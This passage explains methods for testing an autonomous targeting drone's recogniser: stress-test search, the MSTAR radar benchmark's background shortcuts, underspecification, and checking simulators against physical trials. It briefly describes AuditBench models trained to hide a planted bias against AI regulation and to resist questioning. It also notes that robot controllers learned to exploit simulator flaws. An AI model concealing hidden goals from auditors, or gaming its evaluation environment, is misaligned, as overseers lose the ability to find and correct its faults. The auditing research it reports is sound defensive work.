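Testers can also look for failures without an explanation of how the system works. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the conditions around a simulated system and learns which ones bring the system closer to failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, whose networks researchers try to verify, is a related version for unmanned aircraft.

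The study of two-aircraft encounters went as follows:

1. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied a prototype as a compiled program. The researchers could run it one step at a time but couldn't see its internal state.
2. They put a copy in each of two simulated aircraft and drew 100 starting positions from a statistical model based on radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.
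3. The search program varied how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It did this by choosing seeds for the simulator's random number generator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator was too complicated to control every part directly.
4. Each run ended with a large reward if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Otherwise the program lost points according to how far apart they had stayed, so a near miss scored better than a wide one.
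5. At every step the program also received the logarithm of the probability of what the pilots had just done.
6. After each run the program favoured choices that had scored well, while still trying some that it had rarely explored. It made 2,000 runs from each starting position.

The logarithms make the search favour likely failures. Suppose two sequences of three manoeuvres both cause a near collision. The manoeuvres in one have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.1, and those in the other have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, which multiply to 0.001. The logarithms add up to about −2.3 and −6.9, so the likelier sequence scores better. Without this term, the program might report only that a pilot can cause a collision by swerving at the last moment.

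The search found near collisions from 18 of the 100 starting positions. Random sampling found none in a comparison that gave both methods the same computing time. In one case ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below.

In a second experiment with three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of them, conflicting messages between the aircraft led ACAS X to tell all three to climb at the same rate, which kept them at the same height as they converged. The developers already knew about this defect when the researchers reported it, but the researchers had found it without knowing about it beforehand. The experiment therefore served as an unplanned version of a planted-defect test, with a real defect in place of a planted one.

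The 18 percent is not a failure rate, because the program searched specifically for failures. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The search also did not prove that the other 82 starting positions were safe. Some of the failures it found were unrealistic because pilots flew aggressively against their instructions before obeying them, so people still had to judge which failures mattered.

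Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the search when it found cases where only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. The drone's testers could use the same method after every software update to look for situations that the old weights handle correctly and the new ones do not.

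An automated search can only combine conditions that the simulator can produce. The drone's simulator can't produce ploughed soil, so a search would never place a virtual tractor on it. Testers also have to run a physical trial to confirm that any failure the search finds is real.

### Boundaries and adversarial inputs

Once testers have one success and one failure, they can look for the point between them where the system's behaviour changes. Suppose the drone leaves a tractor alone when none of the background is brown soil and attacks when the whole background is. Testers can try a picture with a half-brown background, then one that is a quarter or three-quarters brown, depending on the result, and keep halving the gap. Ten pictures locate the change to within a tenth of a percentage point. This boundary search would give an accident investigator a limit for that tractor in that light,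 but wet soil or a lower sun could move it. The method also assumes that the behaviour changes only once between the two starting pictures.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which pixel changes will raise the score for a wrong answer fastest. Such inputs are a poor guide to what the drone will meet on a farm, because the calculation ignores how likely the resulting picture is to occur. They are more useful for judging what an enemy could do, since an enemy can paint an unlikely pattern on a lorry.

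The best synthesis tools in Casper and colleagues' experiment came from research on adversarial attacks. One searched for natural images that would fool the network when pasted into other pictures. Inspection and search therefore overlap, because some of the most effective inspection tools use the network's weights to search for inputs.

### What each route can offer the drone's testers

| | Inspecting the network | Searching from outside |
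|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights, and for some tools training data or examples of the trigger | A running copy, a simulator and a measure of how close each run came to failure |
| Result | A possible cause, which testers must check | A failure they can replay, whose cause they must work out |
| Likely to miss | Cues nobody suspects, and diffuse ones such as blur or texture | Conditions the simulator cannot produce, and failures the search does not reach |
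| Wasted effort | Suspicion of cues that the network ignores | Failures too unlikely to matter |

AuditBench comes closest to comparing inspection with outside search directly, and the outside tools did better. But none of these experiments compared the two on the same planted defect in a vision system, so the result might be different for the drone. Even in AuditBench, an internal tool sometimes helped the investigator work out what to ask. In one group of models, the investigator found a planted bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in 8 with an internal tool that turned up features about regulation.

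The drone's testers could combine the routes in the same way. Trigger inversion might produce a brown, furrowed smear that reminds a tester of a ploughed field. They could then add ploughed soil to the simulator and run a search that varies the vehicle, the light and the distance.

### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

Planted defects may be unusually easy to find. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create a very strong link between trigger and response, so debugging real faults may be much harder. In one TrojAI round on language models, the organisers accepted a defective model only if each trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, readable part of the network, while a natural fault may be spread more widely through it.

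Planted faults can also be unusually hard to find. The models in AuditBench were trained to resist questioning, and some planted faults are hidden behind a digital signature, which would not happen by accident. Expertise would not help a tester guess that a smiley face means "bullfrog", but someone who looked through the contractor's photographs might well notice that all the tanks were on bare earth. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours also helps find natural ones.

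This uncertainty matters if an army plants defects to judge its own testers, a method that software engineers call error seeding. Suppose it plants ten defects in the drone, and the testers find eight of them along with 12 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers found about 80 percent of the natural defects, so the drone had about 15 and about three remain. If natural defects are only half as easy to find, the testers found about 40 percent of them, so the drone had about 30 and about 18 remain.

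## Target recognition outside the data set it was tested on

The best-documented false cue in military target recognition arose by accident in a standard set of radar images. Researchers have known since 2004 that software can identify the vehicles in these images partly from the ground around them. Networks score about 99 percent on the usual test, but the score does not show how much they rely on this cue, because the test images show the same ground as the training images.

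### What a held-out test measures

Before training a network, engineers hold out some of their labelled pictures as a test set. A network that had only memorised its training pictures would do badly on the test set. If the engineers choose the test pictures at random, the score is a fair estimate of accuracy on other pictures from the same source. It is not a reliable estimate for pictures from elsewhere, so the drone in the earlier example could score very well on summer photographs and then attack a tractor in October.

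Splitting images at random between the training and test sets can also make the test too easy. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A random split can therefore test the network on images almost identical to those it was trained on.

Conditions in use can differ from the test set even when the target is the same, for example when the background is new or the weather is bad. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg first published in 2024 and Air Force Times reported in 2026, the US military's Maven targeting software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, but less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time, though the Air Force Times article gives no human figure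 for bad weather.

If the mix of vehicles in the field differs from the mix in the tests, a larger share of the drone's attacks can hit the wrong vehicles, even if the network recognises each type as well as before. Suppose the drone attacks 95 percent of the armoured vehicles it sees and 2 percent of the tractors. If the tests include equal numbers of each, about 98 percent of its attacks hit armoured vehicles. But in a farming region where only one vehicle in 50 is armoured, 1,000 vehicles would include 20 armoured vehicles and 980 tractors. The drone would attack 19 of the armoured vehicles and about 20 of the tractors, so more than half of its attacks would hit tractors.

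New target types cause a different problem, because a recogniser with a fixed list of labels has to give one of them even to a vehicle that isn't on the list. Testers can only find out how it handles such vehicles by including some in the test.

An enemy can also adapt. The Air Force Times article quotes Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Matviyuk gave no data, but camouflage plausibly makes targets harder to recognize. Testers could collect pictures of the new camouflage and test again, but the result would hold only until the enemy changed the camouflage.

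### MSTAR and its 99 percent

Synthetic aperture radar produces an image by combining echoes that a moving antenna, usually on an aircraft, collects from many positions. It works at night and through cloud. The Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in the 1990s to produce MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images of military vehicles. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), MSTAR has been a key benchmark for three decades. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it.

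The usual version has ten vehicle types, among them the T-72 tank, the ZIL-131 lorry and a bulldozer, with an image for almost every degree around each vehicle. In the "standard operating condition", researchers train a network on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal, and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. This two-degree change is the main difference between the training and test images, because both sets show the same individual vehicles and most of the public images come from the same grass field.

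In tests under "extended operating conditions", researchers may use a steeper viewing angle, add noise, blank out part of the vehicle, or use a different version of it. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, describes a trial with one T-72 in the training set and five others in the test set.

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, compared published results for networks and older methods trained at 17 degrees. Average accuracy was 98 percent at 30 degrees and 76 percent at 45 degrees, where individual methods ranged from 36 to 92 percent. These trials use only three vehicle types, so guessing would score 33 percent. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf also counted more than 17 versions of the standard trial and more than 33 of the extended one, so two papers reporting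 results "on MSTAR" may not be comparable.

None of the most common trials moves the vehicles to a different place.

### How much of the score comes from the ground

Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 MSTAR image to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The network scored 99.1 percent with whole images and 98.5 percent with images of little more than the vehicle.

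The frames show that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. An experiment by Belloni and colleagues, cited by Shaya, suggests that a network trained on whole images uses this information. When they blanked out the ground in images shown to an already trained network, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. Blanking out the vehicle instead reduced it to 27 percent. Some of the drop to 33 percent may have come from the blanking itself, since the network had never seen a vehicle with blank surroundings. It is unclear why the ground differs from one vehicle to the next, because the details of the data collection that might explain it are not public.

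Moving the vehicles to different scenes gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, then tested ten networks, changing one condition at a time. The middle column below shows results for SARATR-X, the network that did best on the standard test. Random guessing would score 2.5 percent.

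| Changed between training and test | SARATR-X (%) | Best of the ten networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard test) | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Steepness of view | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| Direction of view | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| Scene | 19.5 | 33.6 |

For the scene test, Liu and colleagues trained on images of vehicles on open sandstone and bare soil, and tested on images from a city, a factory and a wood. Shaya repeated this test with another network, ConvNeXt, which scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent in the new ones. When Shaya blanked out everything beyond a square around the vehicle in both the training and test images, the score in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent. So the background was misleading the network in the new scenes, although it had helped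 in the training scenes.

Removing the background recovered only eight of the 74 points the network had lost. Buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or add their echoes to the vehicle's, and the square still included some of the surroundings. Even if an army stopped its recogniser from relying on the ground, the recogniser would still fail on more than two-thirds of the vehicles in a new place.

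### Gaps in the reference library

Shaya also measured the effect of viewing angle while holding the amount of training data constant. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

Adding some of the missing training data can make recognition worse on what is still missing. Shaya trained a network on images of all 40 vehicles at 15 degrees and of 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees it recognised the other ten vehicles only 9.0 percent of the time, while a network trained without any 60-degree images scored 22.4 percent. The first network labelled 89.5 percent of the images of those ten as one of the 30. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to treat the steep view as a sign that the vehicle was one of the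 30. A tester who checked only those 30 would have measured an accuracy of 69 percent and missed the problem.

The drone's software update could go wrong in the same way. The contractor adds pictures of tractors on ploughed soil, and if no other vehicle appears on ploughed soil in the training set, the software may learn to treat the soil as a sign of a tractor. The drone would then mistake tanks in ploughed fields for tractors and ignore them. Testers should check that the drone recognises every kind of vehicle on ploughed soil.

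The weapon can measure viewing angle. Shaya suggests calculating the gap between the current angle and the nearest angle in the library, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to ask, but it could hold its fire. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how unfamiliar a background is.

### Training on simulated images

Armies often have no radar images of the vehicles they most need to recognise, so researchers simulate the images. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) used 3D models from the internet of the ten MSTAR vehicles to generate 21,600 images in about seven minutes. Networks trained only on these images identified the vehicles in the real MSTAR images with 86 percent accuracy.

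The simulated ground affected accuracy because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it. Accuracy was 78 percent when the simulation left these bounces out, 79 percent with perfectly flat ground, and between 82 and 86 percent with rough ground. An army without real images could not have known which roughness to choose, so Camus and colleagues trained on nine kinds of ground at once, which gave 87 percent. An earlier study, *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025), reached almost 88 percent by mixing images from two simulators.

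The networks trained on nine kinds of ground averaged 93.6 percent accuracy on simulated test images. This overestimated their real accuracy by about seven percentage points, even though the researchers had distorted the images to imitate the difference between simulation and reality.

Shaya's 98.5 percent is a fairer comparison for the 87 percent than the 99 percent that networks reach after training on real MSTAR images. Those networks could use the field around the vehicle, while the simulated images had randomly varied backgrounds that gave no such help. Shaya's network saw little except the vehicle, and its score is about 11 points higher than the 87 percent.

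Networks trained on simulated images have scored higher on SAMPLE, a data set that pairs about 1,300 real images with simulated ones, identifying almost 95 percent of the real images. The makers of SAMPLE used detailed knowledge of the actual vehicles, although the simulated ground is a uniform rough surface that differs noticeably from the real ground, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) made the task slightly more realistic. The vehicles were no longer exactly aligned, and for two types the 3D model did not match the vehicle in the real images. The best existing method then scored 49 percent, or 66 percent when the training images were also shifted at random. A simulation of an enemy's newest vehicle is more likely to resemble this second case, because it would have to be built without the enemy's measurements of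 the vehicle.

### The Air Force's "90 percent"

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force experiment to the news site Defense One, which published the story under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The article does not show that accuracy fell from 90 percent in the laboratory to 25 percent in the field, though it is easy to read it that way.

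An experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Simpson. The program's confidence in its own answers during this failure was 90 percent. It had performed well under perfect conditions, according to the article, which gives no figure for that performance.

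Simpson named no data set, sample size or written report to support the account. Air Force Times repeated the story in 2026 and said the 25 percent came from "real conditions", but its only source is Defense One, which describes a test. The 25 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many types of target the program had to choose from, because random guessing among four types would be right as often. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result also can't show which of them lowered the accuracy.

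The story is still plausible. Shaya's network, trained at 15 degrees and tested at 60, scored 22.4 percent under documented conditions. Simpson's account adds a warning about confidence scores. A network calculates its confidence from the same picture and the same weights as its answer, so when the picture is unfamiliar, both can be wrong. Testers therefore can't use the drone's average confidence in October to estimate its accuracy that month.

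### Choosing between two weapons with equal scores

If two contractors offer the army drones whose recognisers both score 97 percent on the same held-out test, the army cannot safely assume that the drones are equally good and buy the cheaper one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on the held-out test. Nothing in the process favours the networks that will also do well elsewhere.

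To show how much the performance of similarly trained image classifiers can vary, researchers trained 50 copies of one classifier. The copies had the same design and training pictures and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test pictures, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which copies would be more accurate on pixelated ones.

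The spread was narrower on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was only about twice that on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in medical software, where ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

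A network can score very well on the drone's training pictures by using the shape of the vehicle, the soil, or any mixture of the two. One copy might rely mostly on shape and another mostly on soil, only because they were trained with different random seeds. If soil had been a better guide than shape in the training pictures, every copy would have tended to rely on soil, and testers who found this defect in one copy could have expected it in the others.

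The army should test the exact weights it intends to field, because a good result for one trained network does not carry over to the contractor's next one, even if only the random seed has changed.

To choose between the two drones, the army needs what D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests. It can compare the drones' scores for each soil, season and type of vehicle, and collect a new test set under changed conditions. It can also alter one thing in a picture, such as the soil, and see whether the answer changes. If the contractor trains 20 copies and submits the one that does best in the stress tests, the army will need new stress tests to measure it, because part of that copy's lead will be luck.

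The choice of test can change which radar network ranks higher. On the standard test, Liu and colleagues' SARATR-X scored 96.4 percent and another network, HDANet, scored 89.1 percent. In new scenes, HDANet led with 33.6 percent to SARATR-X's 19.5 percent. Rankings under changed conditions can also depend on how the networks were trained. Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly better than ConvNeXt in new scenes, while Shaya, who trained both networks differently, found it six points worse.

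### Estimating field accuracy with few labels

Unlabelled pictures from the field may be plentiful, but to label them somebody has to find out what each vehicle really was. Testers who can label only a few can count how often each condition occurs in the field and reweight their existing results accordingly.

Let *p(x)* be the share of condition *x* in the test set and *q(x)* its share in the field. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

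expected field loss = average over the test set of [loss × *q(x)*/*p(x)*]

This is the earlier sum over kinds of situation, rewritten so that testers can weight each test image. For example, Shaya's network trained at 30 degrees was wrong 29 percent of the time at 45 degrees and 70 percent at 60. Suppose that most test images are taken at 45 degrees but most field images are taken at 60.

| View | Share of tests, *p* | Share in field, *q* | Weight, *q/p* | Error rate |
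|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.29 |
| 60° | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.70 |

- Test loss: 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.372
- Field loss: 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.70 = 0.577

Accuracy is 63 percent in the tests and an estimated 42 percent in the field. The testers estimated the field figure without labelling any field images. Because each test image at 60 degrees counts three and a half times, 1,000 test images give only about as much precision as 390 images drawn from the field. The testers also have to assume that the error rate at each angle is the same in both places. If the test images at 60 degrees show open soil and the field images show woodland, the estimate will be too optimistic.

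If the tests include no images at 60 degrees, *p* is zero for that view and *q/p* is undefined. All the test images come from 45 degrees and get a weight of 0.3, so the formula returns a loss of 0.3 × 0.29 = 0.087, or an accuracy of 91 percent. Rescaling the weights so that they average 1 gives 71 percent, which is just the accuracy at 45 degrees. The true accuracy is still 42 percent. The test results establish only that the field loss lies between 0.087, if the network is always right at 60 degrees, and 0.787, if it is always wrong. No choice of weights can narrow that range, because the test data contain no information about how the network performs at 60 degrees.

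The drone's testers are in the same position with tractors on ploughed soil, except that a missing angle is easier to notice.

Testers can also run two separately trained networks on the same unlabelled pictures and measure how often they disagree. Whenever the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half the rate of disagreement. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary pictures and on 51 percent of the ObjectNet pictures. The increase was a clear warning, but it showed only that the error rate on ObjectNet was at least about 25 percent. The actual rate was much higher, at 74 percent, because the networks often made the same mistake.

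### When laboratory scores do predict field scores

The network that does best in the laboratory often does best elsewhere too, which makes laboratory tests more useful. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on ordinary and shifted data, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Accuracy on the ordinary data was strongly correlated with accuracy on the shifted data across different designs, training times and amounts of training data. If this holds for a weapon, testers can label one set of field pictures, run several older networks on it, and use the results to predict a new network's field accuracy from its laboratory accuracy.

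Two sets of scores can be strongly correlated and still be far apart, because every network can lose 50 points and keep its place in the ranking. The 50 copies that differed only in their seed showed that a strong correlation also doesn't help much in choosing between networks whose laboratory scores are almost the same.

Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between accuracy in the laboratory and outside it for some artificial distortions and for classifying images of tissue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can reverse when the training data are noisy and contain irrelevant features or shortcuts, so that networks that score higher in the laboratory do worse outside it. Military data could easily meet both conditions, with labels that are hard to check and vehicles photographed on a few proving grounds.

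Liu and colleagues' figures for ten radar networks include examples of both patterns. The correlation between a network's standard score and its score under changed conditions works out at about 0.8 for both a new frequency band and a steeper view, approximately zero for new scenes, and about −0.3 for new directions of view. Ten networks are too few to estimate these values precisely, but the standard score helped predict performance under some changes and was no visible help with new scenes, which an army can hardly avoid.

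A small random sample of labelled field pictures is a better safeguard against a drop in accuracy this large. Out of 20 pictures, a network that is right 97 percent of the time will get about 19 right, and one that is right 23 percent of the time will get about five. To measure an accuracy near 95 percent to within one point, testers would need far more labelled pictures, about 1,800, all from the place and season in which the army means to use the weapon.

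## Comparing simulations with physical trials

Labelled pictures from the field can test the drone's recogniser, but the drone also has to fly, stay inside its boundary and hit what it aims at. Real missions that test all of this are expensive, so most of the evidence will come from simulated ones. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement. To find out which simulated results they can rely on, testers need to run some of the same missions physically.

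### Validating a simulator for one use

Testers validate a simulator for a stated use, because one that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. A flight model might predict very well whether the drone stays inside its boundary, but not what its camera will recognise in rain.

Suppose they want to know whether the drone turns back in time when it approaches the boundary. They could proceed like this:

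1. They choose the quantity that matters, which is how far the drone keeps travelling towards the boundary after the command to turn.
2. They set a tolerance before they see any results. The boundary software leaves little room to spare, so they decide that an average error of 3 metres in either direction would be too much.
3. They fly 20 physical trials, record the wind, speed and load in each, and run the simulator with the same values.
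4. They subtract the simulated distance from the physical one in each pair and compare the differences with the tolerance.
5. They state the region in which the match holds, for example near sea level in winds of up to 8 metres a second.

If the physical distance is longer by 1.2 metres on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 metres, the 90 percent confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.3 to 2.7 metres. The whole interval lies within the tolerance, so the simulator passes. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. A simulator with a true average error of 3 metres or more would pass no more than 5 percent of the time.

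The guidebook advises testers to compare the spread of the results as well as the mean, because a drone could stay inside the boundary on average and still cross it regularly. With these numbers, about one physical flight in six would travel over 5 metres further than the simulator predicted. The guidebook also advises testers to run the weapon's actual software inside the simulation where practical, so that they have to model only the hardware and the surroundings.

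### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

If the testers had flown five trials instead of 20, with the same average and spread, the interval would have run from −2.6 to 5.0 metres. Because it includes zero, a significance test would find no significant difference between simulation and flight. The interval also includes differences of up to 5 metres, far outside the tolerance. The testers would have learned very little, but a careless writer could report the result as agreement.

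Counting successes has the same problem. Suppose the simulator predicts that 90 percent of the drone's dives will hit, and seven out of ten physical dives do. Seven or fewer hits would occur 7 percent of the time even if the simulator were right, so the result is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. But if the true rate were 70 percent, ten dives would have only a 35 percent chance of producing a significant result. An inaccurate simulator is generally more likely to pass this kind of test when there are fewer dives, which gives a programme that wants its simulator to pass a reason to fly less.

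Very large samples cause the opposite problem. After 2,000 paired flights, an average difference of 30 centimetres would be highly statistically significant but have no practical importance. An equivalence test avoids both mistakes because testers must decide in advance how large a difference matters.

### Where the reality gap comes from

Simulated sensors usually perform better than real ones. Simulations often give a robot its exact position, whereas one laboratory robot's estimate, based only on data from its wheels and motion sensors, was off by about 40 centimetres. Simulated camera images also tend to leave out lens flare, dirt and difficult lighting.

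Contact and airflow are hard to calculate, so engineers often simplify effects such as the friction between a gripper and a cup, or the airflow around a small wing, to keep a simulator fast. In *Testing Without Being a Tester*, Barton (2025) interviews Bill D'Amico, a retired Army researcher who oversaw the development of a small parafoil that steered itself to a landing point. Small parafoils behave very differently from large ones, and tests showed that the first contractor's control laws did not work. A second team succeeded with a better physical model, which it corrected during testing for unusual atmospheric conditions.

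Small timing errors in a simulation can lead to position errors of metres. If a command takes a tenth of a second longer to reach the real drone's controls than the simulated drone's, a real drone flying at 20 metres a second travels another 2 metres before it reacts.

People and other machines are harder to model than physics. A real enemy may try something that a simulated one was never programmed or trained to do. The guidebook lists the behaviour of cooperating systems among the things simulations fail to capture.

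The drone's own software can also limit how fast a simulation runs. According to the guidebook, some decision software runs properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulated world makes the results less realistic. In real time, a thousand half-hour missions would take one computer about three weeks. Testers can buy more computers, but they still lose much of simulation's speed advantage.

### A simulator that ranked robots wrongly

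Learned controllers widen the gap between simulated and physical results because training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behavior that exploits its errors. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports a clear case from a test of whether a popular simulator could predict which robots would navigate best in a real room.

Researchers laid out cardboard obstacles in a laboratory measuring 6.5 by 10 metres, scanned the room in three dimensions and loaded the scan into a simulator. Nine navigation programs attempted the same routes in the laboratory and the simulator. Each program made three attempts at each of five routes in three arrangements of obstacles, for a total of 405 physical runs and 405 simulated ones. The researchers compared each program's physical and simulated success rates, and calculated the correlation between them across all nine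 programs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the physical success rates rose in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

With the settings from a 2019 research competition, the correlation between simulated and physical success rates was 0.18. All but one of the programs succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their physical success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them. The programs had learned to take shortcuts by sliding, but the physical robot stopped when it touched something.

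Kadian and colleagues then turned the sliding off and varied the random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order, down from nine. The physical runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

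The best simulator had robots that moved perfectly, which is odd because no real robot does. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of movement error was wrong. A feature that makes a simulator look more realistic can therefore make it less useful, and testers can find this out only by comparing simulated results with physical ones.

The correlation of 0.844 is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same physical runs that they used to calculate it. The sample is also small. With only nine programs, a standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.97, even without accounting for the selection. A fairer test would keep the settings fixed and try nine new programs in a different room.

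### Right ranking, wrong score

Like laboratory tests of image classifiers, simulations can rank systems correctly but give inaccurate scores. *DREAM* (2026) compared three robot-control programs on two tasks in a reconstructed scene and on a physical robot. The simulated and physical results had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 and gave the same ranking, but the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the simulated scores were slightly too high, and the stronger programs still tended to score higher.

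An army choosing between two drones needs the ranking, but an army deciding whether a drone is safe enough needs the score.

Several recent simulators of robot arms produce results that correlate highly with physical trials on at least some tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 physical attempts. Its correlations were less certain for opening and closing things, which had fewer physical attempts. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 on general handling tasks but 0.74 across all tasks. On one task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the robot succeeded in 100 percent of physical attempts and 80 percent of simulated ones, but the way it succeeded differed between the two, which the scores alone would not show.

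*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five control programs and 1,115 physical trials. The average rank correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.40 for the worst simulator, about 0.58 for the middle one and 0.70 for the best. For the middle simulator, the correlation was 0 when the testers changed the lighting or blurred the image, and 1 when they reworded the instructions. Chance can produce large swings with only five programs, but the average clearly hides large differences between test conditions.

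The best simulator was also the only one that correctly ranked the causes of failure. On the physical robot, unfamiliar objects reduced the programs' performance most, followed by rearranged objects. Another simulator made rearrangement look like the main problem. If the drone's simulator attributes most misses to wind when the camera is the real cause, the contractor will spend the budget on the wrong part.

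Simulations predict physical results better when their conditions match more closely. *Practical Recipe* raised the best simulator's rank correlation to about 0.88 by training the programs a little more in it before testing, although too much training could lower the correlation. Earlier, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) improved predictions by copying the physical experiment's conditions, including the number of training demonstrations. Some simulators now generate video of the robot's surroundings instead of calculating the physics. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that such a simulator's correlation with a physical leaderboard improved as the number and variety of trials increased.

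Many simulated results have not been compared with physical trials. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that this is true of most results for AI agents that write code to control robots. It recommends that every report state whether paired physical trials exist, and how many.

### Making 20 flights count as 56

Testers can use paired trials to check a simulator, correct its results, and estimate physical performance more precisely than they could from the physical trials alone.

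Suppose the army wants to know how far the drone misses its aim point on average. The drone makes 20 physical dives in conditions drawn at random from those the army expects, and the average miss is 1.50 metres. In the same 20 conditions, the simulator gives an average of 1.20 metres. The testers then run thousands more simulated dives in conditions drawn from the same mix and get an average of 1.00 metre.

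The last two figures show that the 20 physical dives happened to take place in harder conditions than usual, perhaps with more wind. In the simulator, they were harder by 0.20 metres. The testers subtract part of this from the physical average:

corrected average = 1.50 − *b* × (1.20 − 1.00)

The best value of *b* is the correlation *r* between the paired results, multiplied by the standard deviation of the physical results and divided by that of the simulated ones. If *r* is 0.8 and the two standard deviations are equal, *b* is 0.8 and the corrected average is 1.34 metres. The simulator's estimate of 1.00 metre was much too low, but the method still works because it uses the simulator only to show which conditions are harder and takes the overall level from the physical dives.

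The gain depends on *r*. A share *r*² of the variance in the physical results goes along with the simulated results, and a large number of simulated dives can pin that part down. Only physical dives provide information about the rest. The variance of the estimate therefore falls from σ²/*n* to

σ²(1 − *r*²)/*n*

where *n* is the number of physical dives and σ² is the variance of their results. This makes *n* paired dives worth *n*/(1 − *r*²) unpaired ones.

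| Correlation, *r* | Variance remaining | What 20 physical dives are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 22 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 56 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 205 |

A mediocre simulator adds almost nothing, however many times the testers run it.

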